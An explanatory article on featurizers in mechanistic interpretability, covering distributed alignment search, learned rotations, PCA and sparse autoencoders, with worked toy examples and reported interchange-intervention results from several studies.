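# Featurizers in neural network interpretability: how learned rotations and sparse autoencoders are meant to turn neuron activations into single-concept features

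## What is a featurizer, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A featurizer is a function that takes the numbers a neural network computes at some point inside it and rewrites them in new coordinates, in the hope that each coordinate, or a small group of them, stands for one concept. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers would like to find where a language model represents, for example, the country a question is about, and to confirm it by changing the numbers there and checking that the answer changes. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use featurizers to try to find units that each stand for one concept.

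The two kinds of featurizer most common in the literature are distributed alignment search (DAS) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). DAS learns a rotation of the network's coordinates from labelled examples of the target concept. An SAE needs no labels and learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any given input.

### Activation vectors and two meanings of "neuron"

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of d numbers called an activation vector or hidden vector. This vector is a point in a d-dimensional space, with one axis for each number.

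The activation vector that matters most for featurizers is the residual stream, a running sum that the network passes from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, with a normalisation step left out, as

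new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream adds its information into one vector at each token, so no variable is stored separately. At the last token of a question, that vector may hold the topic, the sentence's grammar and part of the answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) starts from the expectation that one residual stream carries more variables at once than it has dimensions.

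The MLP block first multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Finally, it multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the length of the residual stream.

Interpretability papers use the word "neuron" in two ways. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it for any single entry of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves it for entries in a privileged basis, which is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out, such as those just after the nonlinearity in an MLP block.

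Suppose that only linear maps write to a vector and read from it. If you multiply the vector by any invertible matrix M and multiply the weights that read it by the inverse of M, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, although every entry of the vector has changed. So there is no reason to expect entry number 300 to mean anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues give word embeddings and the residual stream as examples of this. The same argument doesn't apply inside the MLP block, because ReLU acts on each entry separately, and rotating a vector before ReLU gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. This makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual entries there, but does not guarantee it.

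*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters in the model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets of units taken just after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than sets of entries of the MLP block's output, and they suggest the privileged basis as the explanation. Units just after the nonlinearity are best called MLP neurons, while "neuron" alone can mean any coordinate of an activation vector. Mueller and colleagues mostly intervene on the residual stream, so the neurons their benchmark compares with featurizers are mostly residual stream coordinates, and there was little reason to expect each of those to be meaningful on its own. Results for those coordinates may not apply to MLP neurons.

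### How concepts and neurons fail to match

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an MLP neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing this neuron fire tells us little about what the model is processing, and switching it off to stop the model from processing Korean would also damage its handling of citations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the field, traces the phenomenon to work on neural networks from the 1980s.

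A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The addition happens largely in 28 MLP neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. These neurons fall into groups that represent 14 together, and no single neuron represents it alone. Each group computes the sum only modulo some period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A group with period 2 can distinguish odd from even, and a group with period 10 can determine the last digit.

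Why would a network arrange things so awkwardly? There are two standard explanations, and they call for different remedies.

One is that the network may store concepts along directions tilted relative to the neuron axes, even if it has no more concepts than neurons. Suppose there are two neurons, with concept A along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and concept B along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8). With A present at strength 1 and B absent, the neurons read 0.8 and 0.6. With both present at strength 1, they read 0.2 and 1.4. Both neurons are polysemantic, and the first reads close to zero in the second case even though A is at full strength. No information is lost, because rotating the axes to point along A and B gives each concept its own coordinate. *Causal Abstraction* treats this as perhaps the simplest case of polysemantic neurons.

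The other explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to represent five input features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

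Features packed this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. If the features are rare enough, two neighbours seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out these small false readings. A rotation cannot undo superposition, because a rotated two-dimensional space still has only two axes for five concepts, so separating the concepts requires a larger set of coordinates.

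Superposition can occur in toy networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because tilt also produces them, and they can arise without either cause. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron. New coordinates would not help in this case, because the network's activations do not distinguish A from B.

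### The assumption about directions

Talk of tilted and overlapping directions presupposes that concepts are directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues split it into two claims: that one can break an activation vector down into parts that make sense independently, and that each part is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength. On this view an activation vector is a sum,

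h ≈ (strength of concept 1) × (direction 1) + (strength of concept 2) × (direction 2) + …

The best-known support for the idea that concepts lie along directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Network architecture also supports the idea, because networks consist mostly of linear maps, and a later layer can pick out a concept in one step if it lies along a direction.

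The idea that models represent concepts as directions is still an assumption. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak one, in which some are, and they conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. One direction is not enough for the months in Llama-3.1-8B, because their vectors lie around a circle and the natural coordinate is an angle. Finding interpretable directions also does not settle whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues left this question open, but leaned towards the first view because similar features appeared in different models.

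### The definition

Mueller and colleagues follow the framework of *Causal Abstraction* and define a featurizer as an invertible function F that maps a hidden vector h with d entries to a feature space with k coordinates, each of which is a feature. They pair F with a set of indices Π, which lists the features that are supposed to carry the concept of interest.

In this usage, a feature is just a coordinate, whether or not it means anything to a human. Researchers hope it will correspond to a concept. Others, including Barez and colleagues, call something a feature only if it corresponds to a concept, which makes it harder to say that a featurizer has produced bad features.

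Under this definition, a method first changes the coordinates (*featurizing*) and then picks some of them (*selecting*). A method can do one step well and the other badly, so a comparison between methods is informative only if it is clear which step differs. The featurizer's inverse lets an experimenter change a feature, translate the result back into the network's own coordinates, and continue running the network. A probe, meaning a classifier that reads a concept from an activation vector, needs no inverse, so on its own it can be used to detect a concept but not to intervene on it.

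Several familiar methods fit the definition:

| Featurizer | What one feature is | Number of features | Way back | How Mueller and colleagues select |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity map | one neuron | d | nothing to undo | learned mask |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | position along one of the directions in which the data vary most | up to d | exact if all components stay in | learned mask |
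| Learned rotation (DAS) | position along one learned direction | d, of which a few carry the concept | exact | built into the training |
| SAE | strength of one direction from a large stock | usually several times d | approximate | learned mask |

The identity map is the most useful row of the table because it treats picking a set of neurons as using a featurizer that leaves the coordinates unchanged, which makes neurons a baseline for the other methods. The learned mask in the last column is desiderata-based masking (DBM), which trains a yes-or-no choice for every coordinate. Mueller and colleagues apply the same masking procedure to neurons, principal components and SAE features, so any difference in score between them comes from the coordinates. The comparison with DAS is less controlled, since DAS uses labels to build its coordinates as well as to choose among them.

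SAEs fit the definition only loosely. In the form Bricken and colleagues use, an SAE approximates an activation vector as a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The difference between the original vector and this approximation is the reconstruction error. Researchers can add the error back as a separate term, which makes the sum exact but leaves part of the vector belonging to no feature. Arora and colleagues allow this error term as a unit of its own when they look for small sets of SAE features.

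The definition allows F to be nonlinear. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the matrix with an invertible nonlinear function, which includes the linear method as a special case and allows features to be angles on a circle or magnitudes. According to *Causal Abstraction*, rotations should be enough if the linear representation hypothesis holds, but otherwise they will be unable to isolate some concepts.

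### The interchange intervention

Any invertible function counts as a featurizer, so researchers need a test to tell good ones from useless ones. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. It compares the network with a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. The quantities in that algorithm are called causal variables.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the model adds the way children learn at school, and the causal variable is the carry. The base input is "17+25". Since 7 and 5 make 12, the algorithm writes 2, carries 1, and gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 in the tens place, for an answer of 42. The counterfactual input is "30+47", where 0 and 7 make 7 and the carry is 0. If the algorithm runs on "17+25" again with the carry forced to 0, the ones digit is still 2 but the tens digit drops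 to 3, so the answer is 32. The example is useful because 32 is wrong for both sums, so a model is unlikely to print it by accident.

The experimenter then does the same to the network.

1. Run the network on "30+47", featurize the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and store the values of the features in Π.
2. Run the network on "17+25" up to the same place and featurize the activation vector there.
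3. Overwrite the features in Π with the stored values and leave all other features as they are.
4. Apply the inverse of F, put the resulting vector back, and let the network finish.

If the network prints 32, this is one piece of evidence that the chosen features encode the carry. Repeating the procedure over many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network outputs what the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The procedure does not depend on where the features came from, so *PLOT* (2026) treats whole activation vectors, principal components, SAE features and masked sets of neurons as alternative sites for the same kind of swap.

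In this example, replacing the entire activation vector would transfer too much. It amounts to using the identity map with every feature selected, so everything else the vector held about "30+47" would move along with the carry. If the vector already held the finished sum, the network would print 77.

An IIA score should be compared with a baseline. Mueller and colleagues note that with randomly drawn counterfactuals, the swap should change the answer only half of the time, because in the other half both sums have the same carry. They also discard every example on which the model gets the base or the counterfactual wrong, so swapping features that have no influence would still count as a success on about half of the random pairs. The hypothesis itself can also be false. Mueller and colleagues found at best weak evidence that either of the two models they tested on the addition task has a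 carry variable, and they leave open whether the variable is absent or lies in a nonlinear feature space. Feucht and colleagues later found periodic sums in one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, which make carry-the-one arithmetic seem a doubtful description of how it adds, though their experiments did not test for a carry directly.

The two-neuron vector from earlier shows what a featurizer adds. Say the base input contains concept B but not A, so the neuron activations are (−0.6, 0.8), and the counterfactual contains A but not B, so they are (0.8, 0.6). Bringing in A while keeping B should produce (0.2, 1.4). Copying the first neuron from the counterfactual brings in A but cuts B from 1 to 0.16. Copying the second leaves B nearly intact but doesn't bring in A. Copying both brings in A and deletes B. No selection of neurons produces the target, but overwriting the single coordinate along A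 produces it exactly. Featurizers are meant to change the coordinates before any are selected, so that one concept can be moved without disturbing the others.

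## How does a learned rotation separate concepts that share neurons?

In the two-neuron example above, we knew the directions of concepts A and B in advance. The directions of concepts in a trained network are unknown, so DAS learns them by gradient descent. It adjusts a rotation of the activation vector until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates changes the network's output in the way a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

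### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a tiny network that computes logical AND. It takes two inputs, p and q, each of which is 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold these inputs rotated by 20 degrees (0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees):

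h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, and a positive output means True.

| p, q | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | True |

The network gets all four cases right. The hypothesised algorithm copies p into a causal variable V1 and q into another, V2, then outputs "V1 and V2". The first neuron depends mostly on p, so a natural guess is that it carries V1.

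Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the counterfactual input is (1, 1). If the algorithm runs on the base with V1 taken from the counterfactual, both variables are true and the output is True. To do the same in the network, we overwrite h1 with its counterfactual value, 0.60, and leave h2 at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means False. The swap fails because p also adds 0.34 to h2, which we left unchanged.

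Now rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before swapping anything:

y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2

y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2

The base gives y = (0, 1) and the counterfactual gives y = (1, 1), so the new coordinates are p and q again. Overwriting y1 turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward gives h = (0.60, 1.28) and an output of +0.08, so the answer is True, as the algorithm predicts. The same procedure gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100 per cent.

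The failure of the neuron version is easy to miss. Swapping the first neuron gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 possible pairs of base and counterfactual inputs, an IIA of about 94 per cent. But the algorithm predicts False for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always output False would score 75 per cent. Someone who tested only neurons and found the failing pair would conclude that the network does not implement the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call that conclusion spurious because it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

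### Learning the rotation

In the AND network the right angle can be read off the weights. For a real network DAS has to learn the rotation from examples:

1. Write down an algorithm with one or more causal variables, and choose a layer and token position whose activation vector h might carry them.
2. Start with an orthogonal d × d matrix R, so that Rh is the rotated vector. Assign the first few rotated coordinates to the first variable, the next few to the second, and so on. Leave the rest unassigned.
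3. Draw a base input, and a counterfactual input for each variable you want to change. Run the algorithm with those variables swapped in and record its output, which becomes the target.
4. Run the network on the same inputs and build a new activation vector from the pieces (formula below).
5. Put the new vector into the run on the base input, let the network finish, and compare its output with the target.
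6. Adjust R to bring the two closer together, and repeat with new inputs. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.

When all the variables change, the new vector in step 4 is

h_new = R⁻¹ (P0 R h_base + P1 R h_1 + P2 R h_2 + …).

Here h_1 is the activation vector from the counterfactual input for the first variable. The projection P1 keeps the coordinates assigned to that variable and sets all others to zero, and P0 does the same for the unassigned coordinates. If a variable should stay unchanged, its coordinates come from the base.

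The comparison in step 5 uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the target output. If that probability is 0.3, the loss is about 1.2, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1. IIA would not work as a training loss because it only counts right and wrong answers. A tiny change to R usually leaves that count unchanged, so gradient descent would have no direction in which to adjust R.

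DAS needs more supervision than a probe, which needs only examples labelled with the value of the concept. DAS requires a hypothesis about how the concept affects the output, and enough control over the inputs to generate pairs that differ in that concept. The experimenter also chooses the layer, the token position and the number of coordinates per variable. Gradient descent can converge to a poor solution, so Geiger and colleagues train from three random starting points and report the best result.

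DAS cannot train the algorithm into the network because the network's weights are frozen. But R has many adjustable parameters, and with a wide enough hidden layer, DAS can raise IIA even in an untrained network.

### What orthogonality gives and what it rules out

An orthogonal matrix rotates (and perhaps reflects) a space while preserving lengths and angles. Geiger and colleagues describe this as crucial because it keeps the search on rotation rather than scaling. A general invertible matrix could shrink some directions so much that a small change to a feature would cause a huge change to the activation vector. An orthogonal matrix's inverse is also its transpose, so features can be converted back to the network's own coordinates with no error beyond rounding.

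A learned rotation is limited because its coordinates must be perpendicular to each other. Suppose a network stores concepts A and B along directions that are 60 degrees apart. If we replace the coordinate along A with its value from another input, the new strength of A is off by half the difference in B between the two inputs. Replacing the coordinate perpendicular to B instead sets A correctly but shifts B by half the change in A. No rotation of the plane separates the two concepts, although a general invertible matrix would.

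A rotation uses the same direction for reading a concept and for changing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites work on the geometry of language models in which those two directions are not the same in the ordinary, Euclidean sense. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because a variable can occupy several dimensions in DAS, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions.

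A rotation cannot fully isolate a variable that the network represents nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues note that DAS would work in principle with any invertible, differentiable function, but that such functions are harder to train. They expected the linear connections inside networks to make these more general functions mostly unnecessary.

### Learning only the directions that matter

A full rotation matrix is expensive. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors it has about 16.8 million entries, and training has to keep all its columns perpendicular. Most of that effort is wasted if the variable occupies only a few coordinates. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that try to isolate single attributes of cities, people and other entities, therefore learn only the k directions that carry the attribute. Feucht and colleagues do the same, and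 write the intervention as

h_new = h_base + R (Rᵀ h_cf − Rᵀ h_base),

where h_cf comes from the counterfactual input and R now has d rows and only k columns. The formula reads off k coordinates from both vectors, takes the difference, and adds it to the base along the same k directions. Everything perpendicular to them stays untouched. With k = 8 and d = 4,096, R has 32,768 entries.

The short form gives the same intervention as the full matrix. Rotating the k directions among themselves leaves h_new unchanged, so the training examples cannot determine which axes to use within the subspace. DAS therefore finds a subspace that carries a variable, but a single coordinate inside an eight-dimensional subspace has no particular meaning. The exception is k = 1, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses because its causal variables take only two values.

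Feucht and colleagues used this form of DAS to trace the month calculation through Llama-3.1-8B. With "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the counterfactual, swapping the starting month should make the model answer December. They trained on 3,584 pairs and tested on 512. At the last token, just before the MLP block of layer 18, an eight-dimensional swap of the starting month had an IIA of 93 per cent. Just after that block, the IIA dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the finished answer worked instead. DAS therefore helped to show both where the model does the calculation and which directions encode its inputs. It worked less well for plain addition, where the IIA was 62 to 64 per cent for each of the two input numbers, against 97 per cent for their sum.

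### The original tests

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks where they could guess the algorithm in advance. In one, hierarchical equality, the input is four objects w, x, y and z. The answer is True if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both match or both differ. For example, A, A, B, B gives True and A, B, C, C gives False. They trained a small three-layer network on this task, using random vectors as the objects, until it made no errors on objects it had never seen.

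They then compared three hypotheses about what the network computes along the way. It might compute both equalities, compute only the left one, or compute neither and just pass on the identity of the first object. All three lead to the right answer, so we cannot distinguish them by observing the network's ordinary behaviour.

They also ran two baselines restricted to neurons. One was a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons. The other took the rotation DAS had learned and replaced it with the nearest matrix that only reorders neurons or flips their signs. These are the best IIAs in the first hidden layer, where 0.50 is chance:

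| Hypothesised variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Nearest neuron-aligned solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The last row is reassuring because DAS could have made every hypothesis look good, but it did not. The hidden vectors here are ReLU outputs, so their coordinates form a privileged basis, but a rotation still did far better than the groups of neurons tested.

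I would treat the size of the gap with some caution, though. The brute-force search covered only windows of adjacent neurons, because a layer of 32 neurons already has about 600 million subsets of size 16. The search scored 0.60 and the neuron-aligned solution scored 0.73, so the search missed better sets, and some sets may score above 0.73. The perfect 1.00 also comes from giving each equality 8 dimensions in a layer of 16, so the two variables together fill the layer. With 2 dimensions each, the IIA was 0.97, which is perhaps more impressive.

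High IIA doesn't show whether the network represents the equality itself or just the objects, from which later layers could compute equality. To test this, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the left-equality subspace to look for the identity of the first object. The second rotation reached an IIA of only about 0.50, so the subspace seems to represent whether the objects are equal without representing which objects they are.

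The same check gave a different result in their other experiment, where they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation.

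The experiment examined the 768-entry vector of the special token that BERT uses for classification. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the nearest neuron-aligned solution reached 0.51. BERT appeared to have computed word-level entailment and stored it in its own subspace.

But a second rotation, trained inside that subspace to find the identity of a word, reached an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The "entailment" subspace actually held the identities of two words. This explains the perfect score without any entailment variable, because if later layers compare the two words, copying both identities from one input to another also transfers the relation between them. The perfect IIA therefore showed that the subspace was *sufficient* to transfer the variable, but not that the network had already computed it.

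### How large is a concept's subspace?

The number of dimensions per variable is an awkward choice to make by hand. A 1,024-dimensional vector would in principle need 1,024 separate DAS runs, one for each size. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size learnable in a version called Boundless DAS. It replaces the hard choice between swapping a coordinate and leaving it alone with a weight between 0 and 1:

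h_new = R⁻¹ ((1 − M) ∘ R h_base + M ∘ R h_cf),

where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The weight of coordinate i is

M_i = sigmoid((i − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − i)/β).

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the boundaries "start" and "end" along with R. The temperature β sets how blurred the boundaries are. At first β is 50, so a coordinate 50 places inside a boundary has a weight of about 0.73 and one 50 places outside has about 0.27 (if the other boundary is far away). By the end of training β is 0.1, and even a coordinate one place inside has a weight above 0.9999. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round all weights to 0 or 1.

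They applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The task was to say yes only if an amount lay between two given prices, and Alpaca got it right 85 per cent of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly. Two use yes-or-no boundary checks, one uses the midpoint of the price range, and one carries the whole range forward as a single variable.

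In one example of the test, the base input has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and an amount of $1.50. The counterfactual has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and an amount of $9.50. The right answer to both is no, because each amount is outside its range. If the model stores whether the amount is above the lower bound, replacing the base's value for that variable with the counterfactual's should change the answer to yes, because $1.50 is already below the upper bound of $7.50.

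| Hypothesised variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Above the lower bound? Below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The random-rotation column matters here. An IIA of 0.72 sounds respectable until one sees that a meaningless rotation gets about 0.60. Measured from their own baselines, the boundary checks gain roughly 0.4 and the other hypotheses only about 0.1. (An IIA of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's 85 per cent accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model out of a state in which it would have made a mistake.)

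The learned subspaces also transferred to new prompts, which I think is better evidence than the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. Adding irrelevant sentences to the start of the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the best IIA for the two-boundary hypothesis only from 0.86 to 0.83. With the new answer words, the alignment broke down mainly in the last few layers at the final token, where I would expect the model to be turning its conclusion into a particular word.

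In the successful runs, each variable needed 5 to 10 per cent of the space. Other studies have arrived at very different sizes:

| Source | Variable | Dimensions used | Share of the space | How they set the size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feucht and colleagues | starting month | 8 of 4,096 | 0.2% | tried 1 to 8 |
| Wu and colleagues | boundary check | about 200–400 of 4,096 | 5–10% | learned |
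| Geiger and colleagues | word entailment | 256 of 768 | 33% | tried 64, 128 and 256 |

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition, in two versions of a model from different stages of post-training. The learned subspaces have 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions, slightly more than half of the residual stream. A carry is a single yes-or-no value, so it seems unlikely to need that many dimensions.

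I don't think these numbers measure how much space a concept takes up. Wu and colleagues' loss for Boundless DAS contains only a cross-entropy term, with no penalty for extra dimensions, so nothing in it favors removing coordinates that do no harm on the training pairs. A much smaller size than the learned one might therefore also work. Boundless DAS still avoids a manual search over sizes, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how models keep track of which pronoun belongs to whom.

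Surplus dimensions can do harm that a test of the intended attribute alone would miss. Huang and colleagues tested whether swapping one attribute of a city, such as its continent, leaves others, such as its language, unchanged. Larger subspaces generally changed the intended attribute more often, but also disturbed other attributes more often. The basic DAS loss rewards only the intended change, so Huang and colleagues added a second term that penalises unwanted changes, in a variant called multi-task DAS. If the base is Paris and the counterfactual is Tokyo, swapping the continent should now turn "Europe" into "Asia" and leave "French" as the answer to a question about language. A later variant, HyperDAS, uses a second network to choose where in the model to intervene, which removes another manual search.

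### Rotating by variance instead

Principal component analysis (PCA) also produces a rotation, but it needs no labels or hypothesis. It finds the direction along which a collection of activation vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on until it has a full set of axes. PCA is much older than DAS. Barez and colleagues mention that Elman used it in 1991 to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word.

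PCA does not show which components carry which concept, so choosing them is a separate step. Mueller and colleagues use the learned mask described earlier. Huang and colleagues instead train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero. They then keep the components with the largest weights.

In the AND network, whether PCA finds the right axes depends on how often p and q are true and whether they are correlated. If all four inputs are equally common, p and q are independent and have equal variance. The hidden vectors then vary equally in every direction, so PCA cannot single out the 20-degree rotation. If p and q are still independent but p is true half of the time and q only a tenth of the time, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09, and PCA recovers both exactly. If each is true half of the time but they usually agree,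 the hidden vectors vary most in the direction where p and q change together, so the first component mixes them. The rotation that makes the swap work is the same in all three cases because the network does not change.

Real networks can also use low-variance directions heavily. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that was a simple linear function of the input and a hard one that was a complicated nonlinear function. The network reported both perfectly on new data and read both from its last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. The top principal components clearly separated inputs by the easy property but showed hardly any trace of the hard one. The order of learning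 explained part of the gap, which narrowed when the network learned the hard property first.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 768-dimensional activation vectors. Eight principal components captured about 95 per cent of the variance in the layers he tested. When he kept only those eight, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 components, which captured about 99.9 per cent of the variance, perplexity was still 145. The damage comes from discarding components, since the rotation alone loses no information. This result is a reason not to look for concepts only among the top few components.

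PCA can still be a useful starting point. Feucht and colleagues began their DAS runs with directions in the span of the top principal components because this made training more stable. They kept enough components to cover at least 90 per cent of the variance. Gradient descent on the interchange interventions then determined which directions to use.

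## How does a sparse autoencoder separate more concepts than there are neurons?

No rotation can give three concepts a coordinate each in two dimensions. But a network with two neurons can store three concepts, and under the right conditions we can read all three back. Let the concepts lie along directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.50, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.50, −0.87)

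If only concept 2 is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is d2. Its dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The values for the two inactive concepts are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The resulting code, (0, 1, 0), matches the concepts' true strengths.

The same procedure goes wrong when several concepts are active at once:

| True strengths | Activation vector | Dot products | Code after ReLU |
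| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.50, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.80, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row, each active concept lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both come out at half their true size. In the third row, the weaker concept disappears. In the last row, the three directions cancel, and the vector is the same as if no concept were active.

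No choice of weights would solve this. For feature 2 to equal 1 whenever concept 2 is active, alone or with one other concept, adding d1 or d3 to the vector must not change the feature's value. But every vector in the plane is a combination of d1 and d3, so a weighted sum that is unaffected by both has the same value for every vector in the plane.

Concepts are easier to separate when each is rarely active. Suppose three concepts are each active half of the time, independently of one another. In 57 per cent of the cases where any concept is active, at least two are. If each is active only 1 per cent of the time, that share drops to 1 per cent, and the simple procedure is nearly always right.

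### Why rare concepts end up in superposition

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learn arrangements like this one through training. Each network receives a list x of n concept strengths, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important concepts. If the columns of W are the three directions above and b is zero, this is the procedure from the example.

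Two effects on the loss determine what the network learns. Representing one more concept lowers the loss because the network can then rebuild it. But if no perpendicular direction is left, the new concept interferes with the readings of other concepts, which raises the loss. Without the ReLU, storing more than m concepts never lowers the loss overall, and the network behaves like PCA. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no loss as long as only one concept is active. A slightly negative b also removes small positive interference.

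Inputs with several active concepts still cause errors, so whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how common those inputs are. If each of n concepts is independently absent with probability S, the probability that a given set of k concepts is active and all others are absent is (1 − S)ᵏ Sⁿ⁻ᵏ. As S approaches 1, inputs with one active concept matter far more than inputs with two, and superposition becomes worthwhile.

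The five-concept network described earlier also learned a third arrangement, between the two perpendicular axes and the pentagon. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept the four most important ones as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. One neuron can then represent two concepts, one with positive values and the other with negative, and this fails only when both are active. Elhage and colleagues found that the change from one arrangement to another is abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

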